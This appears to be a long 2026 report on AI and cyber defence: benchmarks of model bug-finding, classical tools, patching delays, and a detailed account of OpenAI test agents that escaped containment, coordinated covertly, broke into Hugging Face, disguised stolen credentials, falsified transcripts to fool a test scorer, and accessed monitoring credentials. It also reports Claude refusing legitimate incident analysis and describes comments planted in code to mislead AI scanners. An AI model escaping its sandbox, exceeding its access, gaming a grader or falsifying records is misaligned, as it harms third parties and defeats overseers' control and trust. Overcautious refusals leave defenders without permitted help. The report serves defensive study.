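Part of this disagreement may be chance, because the same model can give different results from one run to the next, as the reruns of Fort's scanner showed. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations of models twice each and found that an average run recovered only 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found across both runs. Together the configurations found 265 flaws, of which the best one, GLM-5.3, found 160. Only 38 of the 265 were found by just one model. That is a much smaller share than in Echo's test, though comparing more models also gave each flaw more chances to be found by a second one.

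The best controlled comparison shows a much larger gap between open-weight and frontier models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same tools and budget to search twelve components of the Windows kernel. The models had the compiled programs but no source code or hints about where to look. A flaw counted only if the model supplied an input that crashed a fresh copy of Windows. Each model could produce three million tokens per component, and the last column of the table shows what it found in the final million.

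| Model | Weights | Distinct flaws | Cost per flaw | Found in the last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 116 | $37 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 56 | $175 | 14 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 25 | $165 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 19 | $11 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 15 | $165 | 8 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 13 | $386 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 4 | $23 | 0 |

The last column supports Sanfilippo's view that models run out of ideas at different points. GPT-6 Sol was still finding plenty of flaws when its budget ran out, while DeepSeek had almost stopped. Every model looked at roughly half or more of the functions that turned out to contain flaws, so reading the right code was not the main difficulty. The weaker models ran fewer experiments, caused fewer crashes or turned fewer of their crashes into distinct flaws.

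DeepSeek was much cheaper, however. Its entire search cost $208, compared with $4,318 for GPT-6 Sol, and nearly half of the flaws it found were in the two most serious categories. A defender could have repeated the DeepSeek search about twenty times for the price of Sol's. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component in this comparison, so nobody knows how much of the gap twenty searches would close. They did repeat the search with Sol under different tool settings, and 58 additional flaws turned up in only one of those runs. This suggests that repeating a search can find new flaws, at least with a strong model.

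OpenAI supported the study with a grant, and its GPT-6 Sol ranked first and also judged the reports. This probably didn't decide the ranking, because every flaw had to cause a real crash and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly identical verdicts on test cases. A bigger limitation for defenders is that the models had no source code, which a company searching its own software would have. The cheap models might do relatively better with it.

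The study also found that 70 of the flaws still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, and only 16 of those were found by more than one model. Over the same nine months, Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in these components, and the seven models' findings matched only 58 of the fixes. An attacker with GPT-6 Sol would have found many flaws that a defender using DeepSeek had missed. But a defender using Sol would also have left many for others to find, so neither defender could have relied on the search alone to keep intruders out.

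## What static analysis, signatures and patching still stop

Even the strongest models miss flaws, so defenders also need other protection, much of which comes from tools older than language models. Static analysis and fuzzing find flaws, signatures detect attacks, and patches remove flaws. These tools are cheap to run and have no aims of their own. They work well against familiar mistakes and attacks, but AI is making unfamiliar ones easier to produce, and patches only protect systems once they are installed.

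### Static analysis

A static analyser first turns the source code into a tree that shows which operation applies to which values. It then compares the tree with its rules. The simplest rules describe a suspicious pattern, such as a call to a function that often causes trouble. In the C language, `strcpy` copies text without checking that it fits in its new place, so a simple rule might flag every use of it. Here is a harmless example:

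```c
const char *user = "guest";
char name[16];
strcpy(name, user);
```

The second line reserves 16 bytes of memory, and the third copies the user's name into them. The name is always "guest", which takes six bytes including the marker at its end, so it fits. A rule that checks only the third line therefore raises a false alarm. If the first line read the name from the network instead, the alarm would be correct, because an outsider could send a name too long to fit and overwrite whatever came next in memory.

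Better analysers mark every value that comes from outside the program as untrusted, trace it through the code, and raise an alarm only if it reaches a dangerous operation without passing a check. This gets rid of the false alarm above, but tracing is hard in large programs, for example when a program chooses which function to call while it is running. The analyser can assume that the program might call any of the possible functions, which brings back false alarms, or it can ignore some of them, which makes it miss flaws. No analyser can avoid both kinds of error on every program.

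Even perfect tracing would leave a gap, because somebody has to describe a type of mistake before an analyser can look for it.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer feeds a program random input until the program fails. A developer writes a small piece of code, called a harness, that passes input to the part under test. The developer also supplies some ordinary examples, such as valid image files. The fuzzer changes these at random and runs the program on each result, often thousands of times a second. Modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so the search gradually reaches deeper into the program. An error detector such as AddressSanitizer stops the program when it misuses memory. False alarms are rare because each failure comes with the input that caused it.

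Zhang and colleagues tested plain fuzzing on the 63 flaws that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted for its final. Under laboratory conditions it found 34, made up of 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The Java programs often needed input in a strict format, which a fuzzer's random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. In one PDF program, the fuzzer kept hitting the same hang and never reached the flaws behind it.

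Some flaws escape both fuzzers and static analysers because the program does nothing that looks like an error. Verdict's *Google’s threat unit confirms first AI-driven large-scale exploit* describes a 2026 case in which Google disrupted a planned attack on a web-based administration tool. Google concluded with high confidence that the attacker had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check because the code relied on the developers' mistaken assumption about what to trust. It caused no crash or memory error. According to Google, frontier models are getting better at finding such flaws because they can reason about what the developer intended.

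This case shows that a program can pass every scan and still be vulnerable to an attacker with a good model, though a single case doesn't show how common these attacks are.

### Signatures

To write a signature, an analyst takes a sample of a malicious program or exploit and picks out features that legitimate software rarely shares. The simplest signature is a hash, a number calculated from the whole file and used to identify exact copies. Other signatures describe a sequence of bytes, or a combination of features such as a known criminal web address and a command that deletes backups. A scanner compares each new file or network message with its stored signatures.

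Creating a detection usually starts from a real attack. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a researcher at the security company VulnCheck explains that the team writes exploits, runs them on its own machines, creates detections from them and then tries to get past those detections. Public exploit examples are less useful than they used to be because fake ones written by AI have become common for well-known flaws.

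Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, and rewriting a few lines can defeat a signature based on a sequence of bytes. If a criminal sends the same program to 10,000 companies and one of them reports it, a signature can protect the other 9,999. But if an AI model rewrites the program for each company, that signature may protect nobody else. The defender then has to look for behaviour that the criminal can't easily change, such as encrypting thousands of files in a few minutes.

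Signatures still stop the many attackers who reuse old tools. The GTG-1002 group used familiar open-source tools, even with Claude running them. Criminals varied their malware automatically long before language models existed, and Verdict reports that they now use AI to do it faster. It also describes PROMPTSPY, malware that queries an AI model for its next step on an infected machine. This is evidence that attackers are trying to evade signatures, but Verdict gives no figures for how often they succeed.

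### The AI Cyber Challenge and other hybrids

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge combined fuzzers and static analysers with language models in systems that ran for about 143 hours in 2025 without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they searched 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws, which gave the widely quoted figures of 77% and 61%. The 77% in the *International AI Safety Report* is this older combined figure for all seven systems.

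The models and the classical tools complemented each other. Models read the code to work out the required input format, then wrote scripts that produced suitable starting files for the fuzzers. When a fuzzer couldn't get past a check, a model could read the check and write an input that satisfied it. If a model's attempt to trigger a flaw failed, the fuzzer could try variations of it.

Zhang and colleagues found that these systems solved 22 of the 29 flaws that plain fuzzing missed. For 15 of those 22, the organisers had shown the systems the recent code change that contained the flaw. As in Fort's tests, the models did well when they had a good idea of where to look.

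The second-placed team, Trail of Bits, avoided the most advanced reasoning models. It divided the work into small, well-defined tasks and used mid-range models only where traditional tools fell short. The result is encouraging for defenders who prefer weaker models, especially since the team came second even though its system largely stopped scoring after the third of seven phases. But the scores are a poor measure of technical ability, because several systems broke down during the final. Zhang and colleagues think that a system that reliably applied basic techniques could have finished in the top three.

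Models were less impressive at judging static-analysis alerts. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's opinion judged 10 and 9 of the 13 alerts in the final correctly. Calling every alert real would have got 8 right.

Forescout, a security company, built a system that runs classical tools before AI models. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) describes how the system searched ten pieces of software that connect devices to networks. Researchers wrote 32 rules based on flaws they had found in earlier work. A scanner flagged code that matched the rules, and Claude models examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit it. The system then tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with people stepping in where necessary. Semgrep recommends a similar arrangement.

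The search produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, and 66 were new. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the checking about 80, not counting the time spent building the system. By comparison, manual code analysis in an earlier project took roughly nine months.

Forescout also tested its system on 82 known flaws, and it rediscovered only 33. It was best at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse at finding logic errors, such as a supposedly random value that an attacker can predict. Using a scanner to select the code a model reads saves money and reduces false alarms, but any flaw that matches none of the scanner's rules never reaches the model.

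### Text that misleads AI scanners

Classical tools have one clear advantage over language models, which is that an attacker cannot persuade them with text hidden in a file. Comments are notes in code that the computer ignores when it runs the program, and a static analyser normally ignores them too. A language model reads them, so an attacker can use a comment to tell the model that the code is safe. Adding a comment changes the file, so a signature based on its hash will no longer match, but a rule that looks for a malicious command will still find it.

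In March 2026 Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic and runs small programs for its customers, noticed a script with thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers, in several languages, that it was legitimate. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes how researchers then inserted similar comments into 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to judge the scripts.

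The models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average without the comments. Detection fell to 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to about 98% when they made up more than a quarter, because the models treated so much reassurance as a sign of fraud.

The fall to 53.3% probably exaggerates the effect of the comments. A few comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models were already bad at large files. Before any comments were added, they detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 17.6% of those over three megabytes. Adding twenty comments to the largest scripts reduced detection to 12.3%. When Cloudflare's results for each file size are averaged over all 100 scripts, detection falls from about 67% to 65% with one comment and does not fall with twenty. Hiding malicious code in a lot of harmless code was much more effective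 than adding reassuring comments.

Individual models varied widely around the averages. One cheaper model detected 90% of the scripts when they had no comments but only 67% when they had twenty. Another cheaper model improved from 65% to 75%. None of the three frontier models did worse with twenty comments. A defender who wants to use a cheaper model for this job therefore has to test that particular model.

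Attackers can also try to make a model refuse to answer. Some have put text on forbidden subjects at the top of malicious files, so that a model's safety rules stop it from analysing the code below. In Cloudflare's test, some frontier models returned refusals or garbled answers when a script contained a thousand comments. A refusal is as useful to the attacker as a wrong answer if the scanning system lets through files that get no verdict, so the system should hold those files for another check.

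Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model sees the code, which an ordinary program can do. It also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones, since a friendly name may sway the model. Ghanem cites an experiment with GPT-4, a much older model, in which trivial renaming changed its judgement of whether code was flawed in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. These precautions don't help with very large files, which a defender would first have to break up or strip of standard code.

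Cloudflare uses a different kind of hybrid to check the scripts that run in visitors' browsers. A small classifier that can't hold a conversation checks every script first. Digital Watch's *Cloudflare adds LLM layer to client-side security detection pipeline* explains that this classifier learns from the structure of the code and that the system assesses 3.5 billion scripts a day. Only the scripts that the classifier flags go to an open-source language model for a second check. This check is valuable because, at that volume, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 3.5 million false alarms a day. But a malicious script that the classifier misses never reaches the language model, and misleading text might still cause the language model to clear a script that the classifier correctly flagged.

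### How many flaws attackers use

The CVE list is a shared catalogue of publicly reported security flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and this share has stayed stable.

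The number of exploited flaws has grown, however. VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November 2026, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) gives for all of 2025. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 in the first half of the year, so the monthly rate seems to have more than doubled since then. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, had concluded from the first half that fears about AI-assisted bug-finding were overblown. That conclusion now looks premature, though VulnCheck may have added some flaws because it learned of older attacks.

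Google's estimate of the exploited share is lower. It saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it newly lists as exploited by the number newly published, so its percentage also counts attacks on older flaws. On either measure, attackers are known to exploit only a small fraction of flaws.

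Defenders would save a lot of work if they knew which flaws to ignore, but knowing whether an AI found a flaw doesn't seem to help them much. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. However, Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their AI tools at the most sensitive software.

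Garrity's figures also suggest that an organisation that installed every patch within a month would have been ahead of the first known attack for roughly 60% of the 495 exploited flaws. Attackers were already using about 116 of the flaws by the day of publication, so even immediate patching could have been too late for those. They were using about 200 within 31 days, presumably including those 116, which leaves about 295 that the organisation would have patched in time. This estimate assumes that a patch was available when each flaw was published and that nobody had exploited the flaw earlier without being noticed.

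Garrity reports a median time to exploit of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, while CERT-EU estimates an average of minus seven days. The two figures may cover different flaws, and a few flaws that attackers exploit in secret for months can make the average much lower than the median.

### Fixing is slower than finding

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 among customers of Synack, a security-testing company, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Companies that pay for such testing probably fix flaws faster than most.

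The delay begins before a patch exists. A researcher must report the flaw, the vendor must confirm it, and it must be given an identifying number. This process can take up to about three months, according to ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*. False reports slow it down. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes a flaw in the SQLite database that an AI had invented. The report received the maximum severity score of 10, and the US agencies NIST and CISA both repeated it. SQLite's creator had to press for its withdrawal.

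Once a patch exists, each organisation has to find out which of its machines need it, who is responsible for them, and whether the update will disrupt anything. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst of the security company KEVIntel says it is practically impossible to patch every flaw, or even all the serious ones. CISA now gives US federal agencies three days to deal with the most urgent flaws, which are those in internet-facing systems that attackers already exploit and can attack automatically. Dewhurst considers the three-day deadline ambitious even for this group of flaws.

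Anthropic's public record of flaws Claude has found gives an idea of the backlog. According to Garrity's mid-year report, the company claimed 23,019 findings, but its ledger listed only 1,611, and 126 had led to published CVE entries. The number of fixes may be higher, because publication takes time and some companies fix flaws in their online services without requesting a CVE number. Large vendors can also patch faster when they have to. Clubic reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July 2026, then a record, and more than a thousand in November.

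Slow patching weakens the case for stronger bug-finding models. Suppose a team can fix 50 flaws a month, and a weaker model reports 60 real flaws a month while a stronger one reports 300. After six months, the team has fixed 300 flaws with either model, but its backlog is 60 with the weaker model and 1,500 with the stronger one. Finding the extra flaws does no harm in itself, because they already existed, but a list of 1,500 unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker. The stronger model makes the software safer only if it helps the team pick the most dangerous flaws or fix them faster.

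In the AI Cyber Challenge, the AI systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. But even the two best-placed teams got about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong, according to Zhang and colleagues, so people would still need to review them. And even a perfect patch for a hospital's software doesn't make the hospital install it any sooner.

### Attackers who read patches

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the update. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, a long message may trigger the flaw. They then write an exploit for the old version and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

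Finding a flaw from its patch is much easier than finding it from scratch. All eight of the small models in Fort's first test recognised the FreeBSD flaw when he gave them the right function, and anyone who reads a patch can see which function that is. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model can therefore probably use some flaws that only a frontier model could have discovered.

Google's figures fit this explanation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, while flaws that attackers exploited only after disclosure nearly tripled, from 2.5 to 7 a month. Google's researchers say AI may have made it easier to analyse patches, but they don't claim to have proved it (Greig, 2026,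 in *Google*). Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, so attackers are not relying on patches alone.

Attackers can move quickly. An AI agent built by Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within seven. An organisation that took Synack's average of 38 days to fix it would have been exposed to the first group for about five weeks.

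Finding and patching more flaws therefore protects organisations that update quickly but can put slower ones at greater risk. That increase isn't inevitable, as the technology firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures without a rise in the number of exploited flaws. But those figures count flaws in the firms' products, not how many slow customers were compromised through each one.

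Signatures can give defenders some time to patch. Dewhurst recommends "virtual patching", in which a firewall blocks messages that match a known attack while staff prepare the real update. Hosting providers recently did this with some success for a serious flaw in WordPress, which runs many websites. The flaw remains behind the firewall, however, and as with other signatures, an attacker may find a way to disguise the message.

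Patching also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. After attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products in September 2026, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update.

Some devices will never get a patch. Clubic describes a Copeland controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators. One of its flaws lets an outsider take complete control of it with a single message and no password. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit the controller's flaws an hour and forty minutes after they appeared in a public database. Copeland had stopped issuing updates for it in March 2026, so a supermarket can only take the controller off the open internet and plan to replace it.

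## A weaker model against a stronger attacker: the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's frontier models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff had to use a weaker model to investigate the attack. Fortune (2026) counts the intrusion among the first few documented attacks that AI carried out on its own, along with a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig reported earlier that month. The intrusion tested real defences, and OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published detailed accounts of it, but one case isn't enough to establish how weaker models fare against stronger attackers.

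### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server, and some reached the internet from that server.

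Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but with its cyber safety filters turned off for the test. Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored.

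| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about agents scanning its research network |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI's staff to a server that agents have taken over |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
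| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained high-level access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together), including administrator-level access to at least one, and downloaded four private repositories of the company's code. They went from the first worker to this level of access in less than 13 hours.

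On 27 July Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the tests they were trying to pass, according to the timeline's summary as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights on several clusters. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it publishes.

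### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an ordinary monitoring tool raised an alert because agents were scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw the agents exchanging messages through a server, but the people on call advised that the test could continue.

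The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. This time the responders found that someone had created an unauthorised user and gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw.

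OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The monitoring tools had worked, but the people who knew about the agents' behaviour didn't treat it as an emergency, so a stronger model might not have helped.

On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know its role in the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later, the monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An attacker that wanted to stay hidden might have tried to use those credentials to disable the tool.

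On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face. The company replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were probably the intruders.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it has deployed since then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI is making this claim with hindsight, and somebody would still have had to act on the alert. Hugging Face, as an outside defender, couldn't have used the same method because it had no access to the agents' reasoning during the attack.

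### How Hugging Face noticed

A language model triages the signals from Hugging Face's security tools. Hugging Face says this system first revealed the attack by connecting several signals. The company doesn't say which model it used.

The system did not get people's attention quickly enough. The break-in began on Saturday 11 July, when agents first ran code on a worker at 16:07 UTC. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. They could run commands inside the company's systems for about 46 hours.

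Accounts of the technical timeline disagree about what went wrong. According to noze, several layers of security produced signals, but nothing combined them into a clear picture during the attack. Tech Trenches writes that the AI system did connect the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. Either way, the alarm was not urgent enough, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

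The lockout was also a smaller success than it might appear. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 1,130 on 13 July. If all the agents had kept running, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger attack on the Monday.

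An AI system with permission to isolate machines could have acted on the Saturday without waiting for anyone, but it might also have shut down much of the business by mistake. Tech Trenches cites OpenSec, a February 2026 study that tested AI responders on simulated incidents containing text meant to mislead them. GPT-5.2 took action to contain the threat in every incident, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%, and it acted before it had gathered evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took action in 62.5% of incidents, with a false-positive rate of 45%. Both models correctly identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they were much worse at leaving healthy systems alone. Newer models may show more restraint.

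### Refusals and the switch to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. At one minute per action, an analyst would need more than seven working weeks to read them all. The staff therefore needed AI to work out quickly what the agents had touched and which credentials they had stolen.

Hugging Face's defenders first tried Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze. Both models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. An investigator and an attacker may well submit the same malicious code and ask what it does, so a filter that checks only the request can't easily tell them apart. Meanwhile, the attacking models were running with fewer restrictions than usual. OpenAI has since admitted the company to its access programme for vetted defenders.

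The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran a compressed version on their own hardware. The agents had split up and encrypted many of their messages, which made the logs hard to read. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the staff eventually recovered. They found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out how the agents had encoded their messages. With the simple search alone, the staff would have missed stolen keys that might still have worked. Hugging Face reduced this danger by also replacing other credentials as a precaution.

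GLM-5.2 also helped to reconstruct the timeline and build a tool for browsing it. The logs contained a lot of misleading material. The security-training organisation SANS describes events full of the agents' own monologues and test code that looked like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

This is good evidence that a weaker model can do demanding investigative work, but the investigators had an unusual advantage. While fighting the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had used as a base. A more careful attacker might have deleted those logs, leaving GLM-5.2 with much less to work with.

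Hugging Face's first account of the attack, published on 16 July, also contained a mistake. The company reported that the agents had used two ways of running code to get in, but according to the later timeline, one of them only exposed files. It correctly reported that the agents had stolen credentials and moved between clusters. It isn't clear whether the mistake came from GLM-5.2 or from the staff, who had only a few days to investigate.

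Running GLM-5.2 in-house kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The staff could check the model's claims against the logs, but omissions would have been harder to spot.

### An investigation with one of the attacking models

Wijk and colleagues faced a similar problem on a larger scale, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than a million entries from the message board. They analysed these mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

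The stronger model was also an unreliable investigator. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, often missed the most important findings, and made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The researchers think a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read so much material in six days.

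They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. They saw no sign of this but were not confident that they would have noticed. Reading about agents helping one another might have made the model more likely to protect them. GLM-5.2 had played no part in the attack, so Hugging Face did not have this worry.

The two investigations don't allow a fair comparison of the models, because Hugging Face mostly wanted to know what the agents had done to its systems, while Wijk and colleagues were also studying why the agents had acted as they did. But a frontier model clearly isn't enough on its own for this kind of work. Tech Trenches describes another study, *Beyond Success Rate*, in which extra computing time made models better at attacking but not at investigating security logs. Investigating well depended more on using tools carefully and choosing the right records to examine. If that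 holds more widely, a weaker model with good tools and complete logs may be adequate for many investigations.

### Were the agents trying to hide?

Britain's NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by AI were noisy. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises the NCSC as saying that these attacks set off noticeable alerts and that organisations with effective monitoring could detect them. The NCSC added that AI's weaknesses as an attacker "aren't permanent barriers". Tech Trenches notes that the comment about noise applied to models released before March 2026, and only to organisations that could also respond to the alerts.

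The July attack involved newer models and was noisy too. The agents scanned OpenAI's network, crashed one of its servers and set off several layers of security at Hugging Face. This gave the defenders plenty of evidence, but the attack still wasn't easy to stop because they had to recognise which evidence mattered. SANS says the early probes were individually too minor to trigger escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful one.

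The agents did try to avoid some kinds of detection. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, for example by disguising a stolen credential so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. In one of the clearer exceptions, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics.

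Most of the deception targeted the test's automatic scorer, which the agents believed would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. At least a fifth of the agents in the researchers' data were interested in altering the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of some commands or their results, although every example the researchers found was a small and obvious trial. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the searching for deception, so it may have missed or concealed subtler cases.

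The agents also sent their commands through well-known public websites. Noze points out that an alarm based on site reputation would not flag this traffic. The agents may have chosen these sites because they were available, rather than to avoid detection.

These agents are therefore a poor model of an attacker that wants to stay hidden for months. They were trying to pass a test, and avoiding discovery by Hugging Face's staff seems to have been a low priority. A spy, or a misaligned system with longer-term goals, would have more reason to work slowly and erase its traces. The agents' skill at falsifying records suggests that frontier models could be much stealthier if they tried.

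### What might have prevented the break-in

AI triage helped Hugging Face notice the attack, and GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct most of it. But none of the company's weaker models or classical tools kept the agents out. Preventing the attack may not have required a frontier model, though.

Hugging Face's staff thought that a skilled human could have found and used the same flaws, according to Willison (2026). The agents' main advantage was how fast they could try new approaches. A SANS expert panel also concluded that nothing in the attack was new, though its members disagreed about how much the incident changes. OpenAI (2026) notes that its models found ways in without access to the source code. Hugging Face had the code for its own systems, so a weaker model might have found some of the flaws if asked to look. Giving GLM-5.2 the pre-attack code would test this.

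Ordinary configuration errors made the damage much worse. Noze identifies three: a shared account had administrator rights by mistake, the intruders could read a key for creating login tokens, and they found a valid key to the company's private network. Software can list every account with administrator rights without AI. Someone still has to run the check and question the results, but this part of the defence doesn't depend on having the best model.

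Some ordinary controls did work. One GPT-5.6 agent stole temporary credentials from a worker, but they gave it access to little else, and Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Other agents found another route. A control that stops nearly every agent may still fail against hundreds that share what they learn. If each of 700 agents independently had a 1% chance of finding a way past a control, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99.9%, and it could then tell the rest. The true figure would be lower, because copies of the same model probably tend to try the same things.

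A defender can also use this sharing against the attackers. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, tested them and posted them for the other agents. Hugging Face could perhaps have found and cancelled these credentials first by searching its public datasets for text in the format of its access tokens. It could also have planted decoy credentials, which SANS recommends because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. If the agent had found and tested a decoy that day, Hugging Face would have had a warning the day before the break-in.

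## How large the capability gap has been since 2024

The Hugging Face intrusion was a single case, so tests under fixed conditions give a better idea of how far apart models are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models dating back to August 2024 on the same simulated attack, and added leading open-weight models in 2026.

### The 32-step attack

AISI's test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four zones. AISI planted a chain of weaknesses that leads from a first foothold to control of the whole network in 32 steps. A model's score is the number of steps it completes before it uses up its token budget. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack, and later raised the estimate to 20.

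*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models. With ten million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, a nearly sixfold rise in eighteen months. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 15.6 steps at about £65 per attempt, according to LLM Wiki. That result is not directly comparable with GPT-4o’s 1.7 because the token budgets differ.

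The larger budget alone raised scores by up to 59%, and an attacker needs only money to use it.

Counting steps overstates how capable the early models were, because the later steps take longer. The best single run up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 would take an expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In April 2026 it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Luck may explain part of the improvement, because a model that finishes 6 of 10 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

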